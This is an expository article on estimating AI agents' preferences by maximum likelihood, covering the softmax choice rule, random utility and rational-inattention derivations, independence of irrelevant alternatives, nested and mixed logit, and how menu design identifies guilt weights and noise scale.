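# Estimating an AI agent's utility function from its action probabilities by maximum likelihood

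## What the method estimates and where it comes from

Maximum-likelihood estimation of a utility function turns an AI agent's choices into numbers that describe its preferences. A researcher writes a formula, with a few unknown weights, for how much the agent values each outcome. The researcher then records how often the agent takes each available action and finds the weights that make those frequencies most probable. Economists developed the technique in the 1970s, largely to forecast how people travel. Since about 2024, researchers have used it on agents built from large language models.

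Suppose an agent divides ten dollars with another player and can either keep eight or split the money evenly. A researcher gives the agent the same request 100 times, and it keeps eight dollars in 27 of the runs. The method estimates the weight on fairness that makes this result most likely. Suppose the agent values an outcome at the dollars it receives, minus the weight times the number of dollars by which it comes out ahead. With a weight of zero, keeping eight dollars is worth 8 and the even split is worth 5. With a weight of one half, the six-dollar lead reduces the value of keeping eight dollars by 3, so both options are worth 5 and the agent should pick each about half the time. Keeping eight dollars in only 27 of 100 runs therefore suggests a weight above one half. How far above depends on how consistently the agent chooses the option it values more.

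The formula in this example is a *utility function*, which assigns each possible action or outcome a number, with higher numbers for those the researcher models the agent as preferring. The fairness weight is a *preference parameter*, one of the unknown numbers denoted by θ. Economists call it the guilt weight because it applies when the agent receives more than the other player. The *menu* is the set of actions open to the agent in one decision, and in this example it has two. The *action probability* is the chance that the agent takes a given action in a given situation. If the agent takes an action in 27 of 100 runs, its estimated probability is 0.27. Researchers usually convert utilities to probabilities with the softmax choice rule, which makes an action's probability proportional to exp(utility/λ). The larger the noise scale λ, the more loosely choices follow utility differences.

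The *likelihood* is the probability that the researcher's model, with given parameter values, assigns to the observed actions. If a weight puts the probability of keeping the larger share at 0.5, the probability of exactly 27 such choices in 100 is about 1.5 in a million. If a weight puts it at 0.27, the probability is about 9 in 100, the highest any weight can give. *Maximum likelihood* estimation picks the parameter values with the highest likelihood. With one menu and one weight, this means picking the weight whose predicted probability matches the observed frequency. When a few weights have to account for hundreds of choices from dozens of menus, no setting of the weights will match every frequency at once, so the estimate is a compromise.

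The researcher usually starts by choosing the form of the utility function and designing menus of options in which its terms conflict, so that different weights lead to different choices. The data are either the agent's choices over repeated runs on each menu or, where the developer exposes them, the probabilities the language model assigns to the possible answers. A computer then searches for the parameter values with the highest likelihood, and the researcher tests the fitted model on choices not used in the fitting.

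### Structural and descriptive estimates

Choice frequencies alone describe only how an agent chose from the menus it was given. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), which describes data much like the example, language models played each of several money-division games 100 times. In one game, they chose between 600 for themselves with 400 for the other player, and 300 for themselves with 700 for the other. A table of these results isn't enough to work out what a model would do if the payoffs were 500 and 500.

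With an estimated weight, the researcher can put the new payoffs into the utility function and compute a predicted frequency. Economists call an estimate *structural* when its parameters belong to a model of how the choices arise, so that the same parameters ought to govern choices from menus the agent has not yet faced. A plain regression of choices on menu features may fit the observed data just as well, but it does not assume that its coefficients apply to new menus. Using the softmax formula does not by itself make an estimate structural. Daniel McFadden, the economist who did most to develop the method, remarked in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that researchers can use "(misuse)" the formula in empirical work without any theory of choice behind it. For a structural estimate, the researcher must also assume, possibly wrongly, that θ stays the same when the menu changes.

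McFadden tested it in the 1970s on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a commuter railway around San Francisco. As he recounts in Access Magazine, planners then used the gravity model, which divided a city into zones and predicted the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time. It was of little use for predicting demand for a mode of transport that did not exist yet. Before BART opened, McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, estimated how they weighed the attributes of their existing options, and computed how many would choose the new trains. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent.

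McFadden qualifies this success, writing that his team overestimated both people's willingness to walk to a station and the number who would still take the bus. Such errors can cancel out in a single total, so a good forecast on a new set of options supports the model as a whole more than it supports any one weight.

Structural estimates also need more assumptions than a table does, and with AI agents, several motives often predict the same action. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gives the example of cooperation in a game. An agent may cooperate because it cares about the other player, expects a favour in return, or has misjudged what the other player will do. Apparent selfishness may come from planning only one step ahead. A utility function fitted without accounting for beliefs and planning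 will attribute all of this behaviour to preferences.

### From psychology to language models

Probabilistic models of choice began in psychology. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) credits early models to L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and R. Duncan Luce in 1959. Luce's choice axiom requires that the odds of picking one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available, and the softmax rule has this property. The psychologists treated choice itself as random, so the same person facing the same options may choose differently on different days.

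McFadden interpreted the mathematics differently. In his *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972, published in final form in 1974), each person takes the option with the highest utility. The analyst is uncertain because they see only part of what determines that utility, and they treat the rest as a random term. Economists call this a *random utility model*. Its probabilities describe the fraction of a population that will choose each option, which transport planners need to know.

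Experimental economists then applied the approach in the laboratory, where they could set the payoffs themselves. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* takes its games from Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's 2002 experiments, in which people chose between ways of dividing money. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 a utility function with one weight for receiving less than the other player (envy) and one for receiving more (guilt). In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium for games in which each player's best move depends on the others' moves. In this equilibrium, every player chooses by a noisy rule such as softmax and allows for the noise in the other players' choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the precision parameter plays the same role in this equilibrium as in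 a single agent's choices.

Studies of language models have used these utility functions more or less unchanged. *LLM economicus?* (2024) estimated the envy and guilt weights of models playing 56 versions of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) posed 240 dilemmas and fitted a separate softmax model to each language model to infer how much it would pay for particular features. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treated the probabilities that a model assigns to the labels of two options as the choice probabilities of a random utility model.

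The random term represents something different when the method is applied to language models instead of people. McFadden's frequencies came from many different travellers, whereas a language model's come from one system that answers the same question repeatedly and generates its text with a random draw. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* therefore drops the variants of the method that allow for a mixed population and attributes the variation to randomness in the model's own utility. This is closer to Luce's interpretation than to McFadden's, although the formula is usually named after McFadden.

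### An early case: choosing whom to befriend

Papachristou and Yuan's *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) is one of the earlier full applications of the method to language models. They took real social networks, including friendships at American colleges and phone contacts within a company, and removed one existing link from each person studied. They then had a language model play that person and choose one candidate from a list of 15 for the colleges or 5 for the company. The list included the removed contact and people the person was not linked to.

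Papachristou and Yuan modeled the utility of linking to a candidate as a weighted sum of the logarithms of three counts: the candidate's existing links, the attributes the two people shared, and their common contacts. They added a random term of the kind that yields the softmax rule and estimated the three weights by maximum likelihood.

| Network | Language model | Popularity | Similarity | Common contacts |
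|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech friendships | GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Caltech friendships | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 1.95 | 0.59 |
| Caltech friendships | Llama 3 70B | 0.28 | 2.43 | 0.84 |
| Company contacts | GPT-3.5 | 1.06 | −0.94 | −0.02 |
| Company contacts | GPT-4 | 0.42 | −1.84 | 0.94 |
| Company contacts | Llama 3 70B | 1.04 | −0.36 | 0.71 |

The terms are logarithms, so doubling a candidate's rescaled similarity score multiplies the odds of choosing that candidate over another by 2 to the power of the similarity weight. In the Caltech network, this factor is about 1.6 for GPT-3.5 and 5.4 for Llama 3.

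Choice frequencies determine the weights only relative to the noise, so a model that chooses more consistently has larger weights even if its priorities are the same. A larger weight is therefore not enough to conclude that similarity matters more than three times as much to Llama 3. GPT-4's weights for Caltech are all larger than GPT-3.5's, as would happen if GPT-4 chose more consistently. Ratios between weights don't depend on the noise level. The ratio of similarity to popularity is about 3.3 to 1 for GPT-3.5 and 4.8 to 1 for GPT-4, so their priorities do differ, but less than the raw weights suggest.

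In the company rows, the similarity weight turns negative for every model. Papachristou and Yuan attribute this to career dynamics, since the models' explanations of their choices showed subordinates seeking out managers. That is plausible, but the change of sign also means that the weights from the college networks would have predicted the company choices badly. The utility function may be partly responsible. Everyone in the company data is either a manager or a subordinate, so "similarity" means equal rank. A separate term for being a manager could distinguish a preference for useful superiors from a preference for people of a different rank.

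The published version, Papachristou and Yuan (2025), adds a comparison with people. About a hundred respondents in each of two settings, a college and a company, chose among three candidates, and the language models chose from the same sets. The three weights had the same order of size for people and models. The fitted choice probabilities were also close. The distance between them, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), was typically below 0.10 and always below 0.32. The models' decisions were considerably more uniform than the people's.

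### What researchers do with the estimates

The method is most often used to compare models with each other or with people. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, estimated the Fehr–Schmidt weights from money-division games and found more aversion to inequality than people typically show in experiments. *LLM economicus?* had reported higher guilt weights than people's but lower envy weights. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because "inequality aversion" covers both weights and a model can be high on one and low on the other, which the frequency of equal splits alone would not show.

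A second use is to check whether an agent pursues its intended objective. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had language models diagnose patients or defer the decision, and estimated how much weight each model implicitly gave a missed illness relative to a false alarm. They then told the models which weights to use and estimated again. The implied ratios usually moved towards the instructed ones, but some fell short, some overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way. Reading the models' answers one at a time would hardly have shown this, because a single diagnosis is compatible with many ratios.

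Another use of the method is prediction, which is what McFadden built it for. Abels and colleagues fitted language models' preferences in one game about shared resources and used the fitted preferences to predict play in others, with some success.

None of these uses requires that the agent contain a utility function. A program could draw a random number and keep the larger share of the ten dollars with probability 0.27. It would have no representation of fairness or of the other player, yet the method would give it the same guilt weight as the agent in the example. Testing more menus would expose this program, because its choices would not respond to the payoffs. But more menus would only narrow the range of mechanisms that could produce an agent's behaviour. Yamin and colleagues state that their technique describes models' observable behaviour and leaves the internal mechanism open. McFadden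 took a similar view of commuters. He wrote that forecasts that assume people maximize their self-interest are often about right because people learn rules that keep them close to it, whether or not they actually maximize it.

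## The softmax choice rule: why higher utility should mean more frequent choice

The agent that kept eight dollars in 27 of 100 runs has a guilt weight above one half, and how far above depends on the noise scale λ. The softmax choice rule makes this dependence exact. It gives the probability that an agent takes action a as

P(a) = exp(u(a)/λ) / Σ exp(u(a′)/λ)

where u(a) is the utility of a and the sum runs over every action a′ on the menu. The exponential is positive whatever the utility, so every action has some chance, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

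To compare two actions, divide P(a) by P(b). The denominators are the same and cancel:

P(a)/P(b) = exp((u(a) − u(b))/λ)

The odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference in their utilities divided by λ. Suppose one of two actions has a utility 2 higher than the other. At λ = 0.5 the odds are exp(4), or about 55 to 1, and the agent takes the better action 98% of the time. At λ = 2 it does so 73% of the time, and at λ = 10 only 55%.

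In the ten-dollar example, keeping eight dollars is worth 8 − 6β, where β is the guilt weight, and the even split is worth 5. The logarithm of 27-to-73 odds is about −0.99, so (3 − 6β)/λ is about −0.99 and β is about 0.5 + 0.17λ. The guilt weight is therefore 0.58 if λ is 0.5 and 0.83 if λ is 2.

Adding the same number to every utility leaves the odds unchanged, and so does doubling every utility together with λ. It is therefore common to set λ to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) do in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The ten-dollar example instead counts each dollar received as one unit of utility, so λ is an amount of money.

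As λ approaches zero, the agent takes the best action every time, splitting its choices equally between any that tie for best. As λ grows without limit, all actions become equally probable. As λ falls, the best action becomes steadily more probable, but the probability of a second-best action can rise and then fall, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* points out. The table gives the probabilities for a menu of three actions with utilities 10, 9 and 0.

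| Noise scale λ | Utility 10 | Utility 9 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.5% | 34.2% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 41.9% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

The middle action gains at first because the agent stops taking the worst one, and loses later because the agent also learns to tell 9 from 10. So a rise in an action's frequency, like a larger fitted weight, may only mean that the agent's choices have become less noisy. (λ is not the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model draws its next word.)

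### Utility plus a random term

Three standard derivations explain why choices should follow this formula and not some other increasing function of utility. They make quite different assumptions about the agent.

In a random utility model, the agent always takes the action a with the highest value of u(a) + λε(a), where ε(a) is a random number drawn independently for each action in each decision. The draws all come from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)).

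Suppose the draw for action a comes out at t. Then a beats a rival b whenever b's draw is below t + (u(a) − u(b))/λ, which has probability

exp(−exp(−t) × exp((u(b) − u(a))/λ))

Because the draws are independent, the probability that a beats all its rivals is the product of these terms, and multiplying exponentials amounts to adding their exponents. It remains to average over every value that t could have taken, weighting each by the Gumbel density exp(−t) × exp(−exp(−t)). The second factor of the density has the same form as the terms for the rivals and can join their sum as the term for a itself. Let S be the sum of exp((u(b) − u(a))/λ) over the whole menu, a included. Then

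P(a) = ∫ exp(−t) × exp(−S × exp(−t)) dt

Substituting s = exp(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−S × s) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(u(a)/λ) gives the softmax rule.

In the derivation, λ sets the size of the random term. The term's standard deviation is about 1.28λ, by the variance formula in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a course chapter on travel choice. If λ is two dollars, each option's total fluctuates by around 2.6 dollars from one decision to the next, so an advantage of two dollars is often too small to get an option chosen.

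This agent makes no mistakes, since the random terms are part of what it values. We cannot rule out this description of a language model from choice frequencies alone, though it may seem unlikely. A program can draw from the softmax distribution by adding Gumbel noise to each utility and choosing the option with the largest total, so an agent that randomizes and an agent whose tastes fluctuate in this way produce identical choice frequencies.

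The Gumbel distribution has little justification except that it gives the integral a closed form, which Krishnamurthy (2025) notes when introducing it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. McFadden proved that no other distribution of independent, identically distributed noise gives the softmax rule. (He called the Gumbel distribution the Weibull distribution, a name statisticians now use for a different one.) Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, remark that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the noise should take this form.

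### Luce's axiom

Luce's derivation does without any account of why choices vary. It starts from his axiom that the odds between two options are the same on every menu that contains both. Pick some option r as a yardstick, and let w(x) be the odds of choosing x over r. By the axiom those odds hold on any menu, so the odds between x and y must be w(x)/w(y). The probabilities on a menu have to add up to one, which leaves only

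P(x) = w(x) / Σ w(y)

with the sum again over the menu. If the agent chooses every option at least occasionally, each w(x) is positive and can be rewritten as exp(u(x)/λ), which turns the formula into the softmax rule.

The rewriting is harmless as long as "utility" just means whatever number fits. Once utility is a formula in dollars, the exponential becomes an additional assumption, which *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* states separately from the axiom. Setting w(x) equal to u(x) would also satisfy the axiom. Under that rule, a purely selfish agent choosing between eight dollars and five takes the larger amount 62% of the time, and doubling both amounts doesn't change this. Under softmax with λ = 2, it takes the larger amount 82% of the time with the original amounts and 95% after the doubling, because the gap grows from three dollars to six.

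Whether an agent's choices become that much sharper at higher stakes is an empirical question. The same paper reports Wilcox's 2011 warning that precision is not comparable between contexts unless the analyst rescales utility within each. If an agent's choice frequencies stay the same when every payoff is a hundred times larger, its λ has changed by a factor of a hundred, and a value estimated in ten-dollar games cannot predict choices in thousand-dollar ones.

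### Randomness at a price

Another route lets the agent pick the probabilities themselves. In the entropy-regularized version, the agent maximizes its expected utility plus λ times the entropy of its choice. Entropy measures randomness: it is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally probable. The agent's objective is

Σ P(a) × u(a) − λ × Σ P(a) × log P(a)

A small increase in P(a) changes this total at the rate u(a) − λ × log P(a) − λ. When the probabilities maximize the total, this rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could increase the total by shifting some probability from one action to another. So log P(a) equals u(a)/λ plus a constant, which is the softmax rule again.

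Suppose two actions have utilities 2 and 0, and λ = 2. An agent that always takes the better action scores 2. An agent that chooses by coin toss has an expected utility of 1, but the entropy bonus raises its score to 2.39. The softmax rule, which picks the better action 73% of the time, achieves the maximum score of 2.63.

Taken literally, this agent gives up utility for the sake of being unpredictable, which seems an odd thing to want. Matějka and McKay get nearly the same formula from an agent with no taste for randomness. Their agent doesn't know at the outset what each action pays. It can investigate before choosing, at a cost of λ for each unit by which it reduces its uncertainty. The cost is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions it would have to ask. Since complete certainty is rarely worth the price, the agent stops early and sometimes picks the wrong action. Matějka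 and McKay show that its best plan leads to

P(a) = P⁰(a) × exp(u(a)/λ) / Σ P⁰(a′) × exp(u(a′)/λ)

where P⁰(a) is the frequency with which the agent takes a on average, across all the payoffs it considers possible. If the actions look alike before it investigates, the P⁰ terms are equal and cancel, which leaves the softmax rule.

If the actions don't look alike, the agent's choice depends on how well an action usually pays as well as on its payoff this time. With a utility gap of 2 and λ = 2, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time under softmax. Suppose, though, that this action usually pays badly, so that the agent takes it only 20% of the time when averaged over possible payoffs. The odds then fall to a quarter of their softmax value, and the agent takes the better action only about 40% of the time. A researcher who fitted the plain softmax rule would conclude that the agent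 prefers the other action.

All of these accounts lead to the same formula, so a good fit is not evidence for any one of them over the others. More generally, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) proved in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for any single set of starting beliefs, a model of costly attention can reproduce the choice probabilities of any random utility model with additive noise, given a suitable measure of the cost of information. To tell the two kinds of model apart, a researcher would have to change what the agent believes before it chooses.

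### When the better action is not the more frequent one

Higher utility leads to more frequent choice in a random utility model even if the noise isn't Gumbel, as long as it is independent and has the same distribution for every action. Suppose a has a higher utility than b, and consider any set of noise draws that leads the agent to choose b. Swapping the draws of a and b gives an equally probable set. With the swapped draws, the agent chooses a, because a has a higher utility than b and now has the draw that let b win. Every case in which the agent chooses b therefore has an equally probable counterpart in which it chooses a, so it chooses a at least as often as b.

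The swap fails if the actions have different amounts of noise. Suppose action A has a utility of 0.1 and no noise, while B and C each have a utility of 0 and very large, independent, symmetric noise. A has the highest average utility, but the agent chooses it only when utility plus noise is below 0.1 for both B and C. Each is below 0.1 about half the time, so the agent chooses A about 25% of the time and B and C about 37.5% each. A softmax fit to these frequencies would place A's utility 0.41λ below the other two, which reverses the true order. With five noisy alternatives instead of two, the agent would choose A about 3% of the time.

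Something like this could easily happen with an AI agent. A menu might contain a sure payment and several gambles whose values the agent has to work out. Its arithmetic errors would then affect only the gambles. An agent that mildly prefers the sure payment could therefore choose it least often.

Limited information can also make an agent choose an action less often after its payoff improves, as an example from Matějka and McKay shows. There are two equally probable states of the world. Action 1 pays −2 in the first state and 4 in the second. Action 2 pays 0 in the first and −2 in the second. Before choosing, the agent gets a reading of what action 2 will pay, accurate to within 1. Payoffs of 0 and −2 are far enough apart for the reading to identify the state, so the agent takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second. If action 2 instead paid 0 in both states, the reading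 would carry no information about the state, and the agent would always take action 1 because its average payoff is higher. The frequency of action 2 would therefore fall from a half to zero.

Even when the frequency of a choice rises with its utility exactly as softmax requires, it need not rise with the preference parameter the researcher wants to estimate. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* cites Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) for this point about risk attitudes. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 chooses between a sure five dollars and an even chance of twelve dollars or nothing. Economists often model risk aversion by giving x dollars the utility (1 − exp(−cx))/c, where a larger c means stronger risk aversion.

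With c close to zero, the agent takes the sure five dollars 27% of the time. This rises to 61% at c = 0.1 and 72% at c = 0.3, as it should for a more cautious agent, but then falls to 62% at c = 1 and 52% at c = 5. A large c flattens the utility curve, so differences in utility shrink relative to λ and the agent looks indifferent, even though a large c is meant to represent extreme caution. A researcher who observes a frequency of about 61% therefore cannot tell a mild dislike of risk from a strong one. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* sets the utility of the best outcome to 1 and of the worst to 0 throughout, and in this example this makes the frequency rise steadily with c.

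### When the rule cannot fail

The claim that agents choose higher-utility actions more often can also be true by construction. Suppose an agent facing three actions takes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the researcher allows each action its own free utility. Solving the softmax formula for utility gives

u(a) = λ × log P(a) + constant

With λ = 1 and the utility of the least frequent action set to zero, the utilities are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. They fit the frequencies perfectly, but any three frequencies above zero can be fitted perfectly in this way. The utilities are the frequencies on a logarithmic scale, so saying that the agent takes the first action most often because it has the highest utility explains nothing. The same holds for agents that act over many steps. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of an agent's action probabilities is always a reward function that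 accounts for its behavior exactly.

The claim becomes testable when a few parameters have to account for many menus. Suppose the earlier agent, which keeps eight of ten dollars 27% of the time, now chooses between keeping x dollars and splitting evenly. Under the guilt-weight utility function, the utility gap between these options is (x − 5)(1 − 2β), so the log-odds of keeping x dollars must be proportional to x − 5. Given the observed 27%, the model predicts that the agent will keep seven dollars 34% of the time and nine dollars 21% of the time. If it keeps seven dollars in 60 of 100 runs, no guilt weight and λ can fit both results, and something in the model is wrong.

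These predictions hold for every pair of values on the line β = 0.5 + 0.17λ, so the extra menus test the model but can't identify which pair describes the agent. Estimating β and λ separately requires a different kind of menu.

A failed prediction doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. The agent might care about something other than guilt, its λ might change with the stakes, or its choices might not follow the softmax rule. Researchers usually change the utility function first because that is the part that interests them, but the choice rule also makes a strong assumption about menus with more than two actions.

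### Duplicate options

That assumption is Luce's axiom, which economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If it holds, a researcher can estimate preferences from small menus and apply them to large ones.

The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that the softmax rule gives absurd results when two options are nearly the same. In the usual telling, which Matějka and McKay repeat, a traveller takes a red bus half the time and a train half the time. The company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its color. Softmax keeps the odds between the train and the red bus even, and the blue bus is as good as the red one, so each option gets a third. The train's share therefore falls from a half to a third, though one would expect it to stay at a half and the two buses to split the rest.

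Options for language models are written in words, so it is easy to include near-duplicates by accident. Suppose a researcher adds a third option, "give the other player two dollars", to the choice between keeping eight dollars and splitting evenly. The new option describes the same division as keeping eight. If the agent follows the softmax rule, the odds become 73 to 27 to 27, and it chooses the unequal division 43% of the time instead of 27%.

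If the agent instead recognizes the duplicate, it splits evenly 73% of the time as before and takes each version of the unequal division 13.5% of the time. A softmax model fitted to this menu then overstates the guilt weight. At λ = 1, the estimate rises from 0.67 with the two-option menu to 0.78, even though the agent's preferences are the same and only the wording of the menu changed.

In a random utility model, the error comes from assuming that the noise is independent across options. Anything that makes a traveller favor the red bus on a given morning, such as rain or a late start, also favors the blue bus, so the two buses' random terms should be correlated. Replacing the Gumbel distribution with another one does not help if the draws remain independent. McFadden makes the point more generally with the example of a pony and two bicycles that differ only in color. Any rule that computes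 choice probabilities from average utilities alone must give three equally good options a third each, because it has no information about which options are similar.

### Probit, nested logit and mixed logit

*Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023), a set of lecture notes, presents probit and nested logit as remedies for some of these limitations. Probit models use normally distributed noise, as Thurstone did in 1927. If the noise is independent across options, probit behaves much like softmax and has the same problem with the two buses. Allowing the noise to be correlated across options and, if necessary, larger for some options than others fixes this, and also handles the case of the sure payment among gambles. As the correlation between the two buses' noise approaches one, the train's share returns to a half.

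This model has no formula for the choice probabilities, and in 1976 McFadden considered calculating them impractical for menus of more than four options. Computers now approximate them by simulation. But the number of correlations grows roughly with the square of the menu size, and the data must be sufficient to estimate all of them.

Nested logit sorts the options into groups, with noise correlated within each group and independent between groups, and still gives a formula for the choice probabilities. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* derives the model from the bus problem by relaxing the independence assumption. A parameter m between 0 and 1 describes how distinct the members of a group are. If the train and both buses have the same utility and the buses form a group, the train's share is 1/(1 + 2^m). This is one third at m = 1, as in softmax, 41% at m = 0.5, and approaches one half as m approaches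 zero. The model's weaknesses are that the researcher must decide in advance which options belong together and that the independence property still holds within each group.

Mixed logit relaxes a different assumption, that the preference parameters are the same in every choice. Choices still follow the softmax rule for given parameters, but the predicted frequency is an average over the parameters' possible values. Suppose the agent prefers the train by 5λ in half of all runs and prefers buses by the same amount in the other half. With one bus on the menu, the train's share is 50%. Adding the blue bus lowers the train's share only to 49.5%, because the new bus takes almost all of its share from the old one. In a human population, the parameters vary because people have different tastes, but for a single language model they would have to reflect something that differs between runs, such as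 whether it interprets the game as a business deal or as a favor between friends.

Researchers tend to start with softmax and treat the alternatives as fallbacks. In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) use softmax to model networks of language models that pass answers to one another, where each model may be truthful, hallucinating or undecided. They propose switching to mixed or nested logit if tests reject the independence property. Nested logit is suitable when the researcher suspects that similarity among options is the cause and knows which options are alike. If the suspected cause is that the agent's priorities vary, mixed logit is the better choice.

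All of these models are random utility models, in which adding an option can never make an existing option more likely to be chosen. Matějka and McKay construct a case where it does. An agent can take a safe action that yields one half, or a risky action that yields 1 in an unlikely state and 0 otherwise. Learning the state isn't worth the effort, so the agent always takes the safe action. Then it is offered a third action, which yields a large gain in the likely state and an equally large loss in the unlikely one. Learning about the state is now worthwhile. When the agent finds evidence of the unlikely state, it avoids the new action and takes the risky one, which it had never taken before. An AI agent that can run a search before it acts might behave in the same way, and no correlation or grouping of the noise would capture this behavior.

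## Choosing a utility function and decisions that can identify it

If an agent only ever divides a fixed ten dollars, a researcher cannot estimate its guilt weight separately from its noise scale λ, however many choices the agent makes. The researcher can avoid this by working out, before collecting data, on which menus different parameter values predict different choices. Those menus depend on the utility function, so the researcher has to choose the function first.

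### Which outcomes enter the function

A utility function for dividing money needs at least the agent's own payoff. Anything else in it is a hypothesis about what the agent responds to. Fehr and Schmidt's hypothesis is that people dislike unequal payoffs, with an envy weight α for being behind and a guilt weight β for being ahead:

u = own − α × max(0, other − own) − β × max(0, own − other)

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the agent's utility is 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5 when it receives eight dollars and the other player receives two, and 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 when the amounts are reversed.

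Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the envy weight α is at least as large as the guilt weight β, and that β lies between 0 and 1. A person with β above 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar. These are assumptions about people, and there is little reason to impose them on an AI agent. In language models, α could easily be smaller than β, since *LLM economicus?* reported more guilt and less envy in them than in people.

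The function leaves out the total amount of money, the other player's intentions and what that player did earlier. If the agent cares about one of these, the estimated weights will partly reflect it. For example, an agent that dislikes waste will keep more when splitting destroys money, which will lower the estimated guilt weight.

When outcomes are risky, researchers usually assume *expected utility*. The agent values an option at the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

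U = Σ p(x) × u(x)

The curvature of u determines the attitude to risk. A common form is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), in which

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

and u(x) = log x when γ = 1. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the average payoff. At γ = 0.5, an even chance of $10 or $40 has the same utility as a sure $22.50, although its average payoff is $25. That sure amount is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*.

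The exponential form from the ten-dollar examples, with parameter c, has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). A CARA agent ranks gambles the same way if $100 is added to every outcome, while an agent with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) keeps its ranking if every outcome is multiplied by 100. Choosing between the two forms therefore means assuming how the agent's caution changes with the stakes.

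The two examples also differ in how their parameters enter the utility function. Fehr and Schmidt's function is linear in α and β, though not in the payoffs. On a menu of two options, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the differences between the options in own payoff, shortfall and lead, with weights 1/λ, −α/λ and −β/λ. The researcher can therefore estimate the weights by ordinary logistic regression, whose likelihood has no misleading secondary peaks. In CRRA utility, γ is an exponent, so the likelihood may have secondary peaks. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) gives the danger of stopping at such a peak as one reason for using Bayesian methods instead of maximum likelihood.

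### Fixing the level and the scale

Suppose an agent can keep ten dollars and leave the other player two, or split the money equally. In menu 1 an equal split gives each player six dollars. In menu 2 it gives each player four. The agent is never behind, so envy plays no part and the utility function reduces to

u = own − β × max(0, own − other)

Keeping is worth 10 − 8β on both menus, and splitting is worth 6 on menu 1 and 4 on menu 2.

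Since only utility differences matter, an extra three dollars for taking part would not change the agent's choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses this fact by letting each prompt raise or lower the scores of all possible answers by the same amount. That shift cancels within a menu, so it doesn't need to be estimated. For the same reason, choices cannot reveal whether an agent likes or dislikes the situation as a whole. A bonus for only one option, such as a tendency to pick whatever comes first, does not cancel.

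The scale of the utility function is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to fix either λ or one of the weights. In the running example, the weight on the agent's own payoff is 1, so β is the number of dollars the agent would give up to reduce its lead by one dollar. If the researcher sets λ to 1 instead, the weight on the agent's own payoff becomes 1/λ and the guilt weight becomes β/λ, where λ and β are the values under the original scaling.

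That change turns a guilt weight of 0.75 into 0.375 for an agent whose λ was two dollars, but leaves it at 0.75 for an agent whose λ was one dollar. As with the friendship weights, we can compare agents only by the ratio of one weight to another, here the guilt weight to the weight on own payoff.

Dividing by the weight on own payoff works only if the agent cares about its own payoff. An AI agent playing for points it can't spend may care very little about them. The denominator is then near zero, and a small change in the data can turn a large positive guilt weight into a large negative one.

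### Menus that separate the parameters

Suppose the agent keeps the ten dollars in 27% of its runs on menu 1. The log-odds are −0.99, so (4 − 8β)/λ must equal −0.99. A guilt weight of 0.75 with λ = 2.01 and a guilt weight of 1 with λ = 4.02 fit equally well. More runs on menu 1 would never let us distinguish a moderately guilty agent that chooses fairly consistently from a guiltier one that chooses more erratically.

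On menu 2 the utility gap is 6 − 8β. The first pair of values now predicts that the agent will keep the money 50% of the time, and the second predicts 38%. More generally, if L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds of keeping on the two menus, subtracting one equation from the other gives

λ = 2 / (L₂ − L₁)

and β then follows from either menu. Exactly one pair of values fits both choice probabilities, which is what *identification* means.

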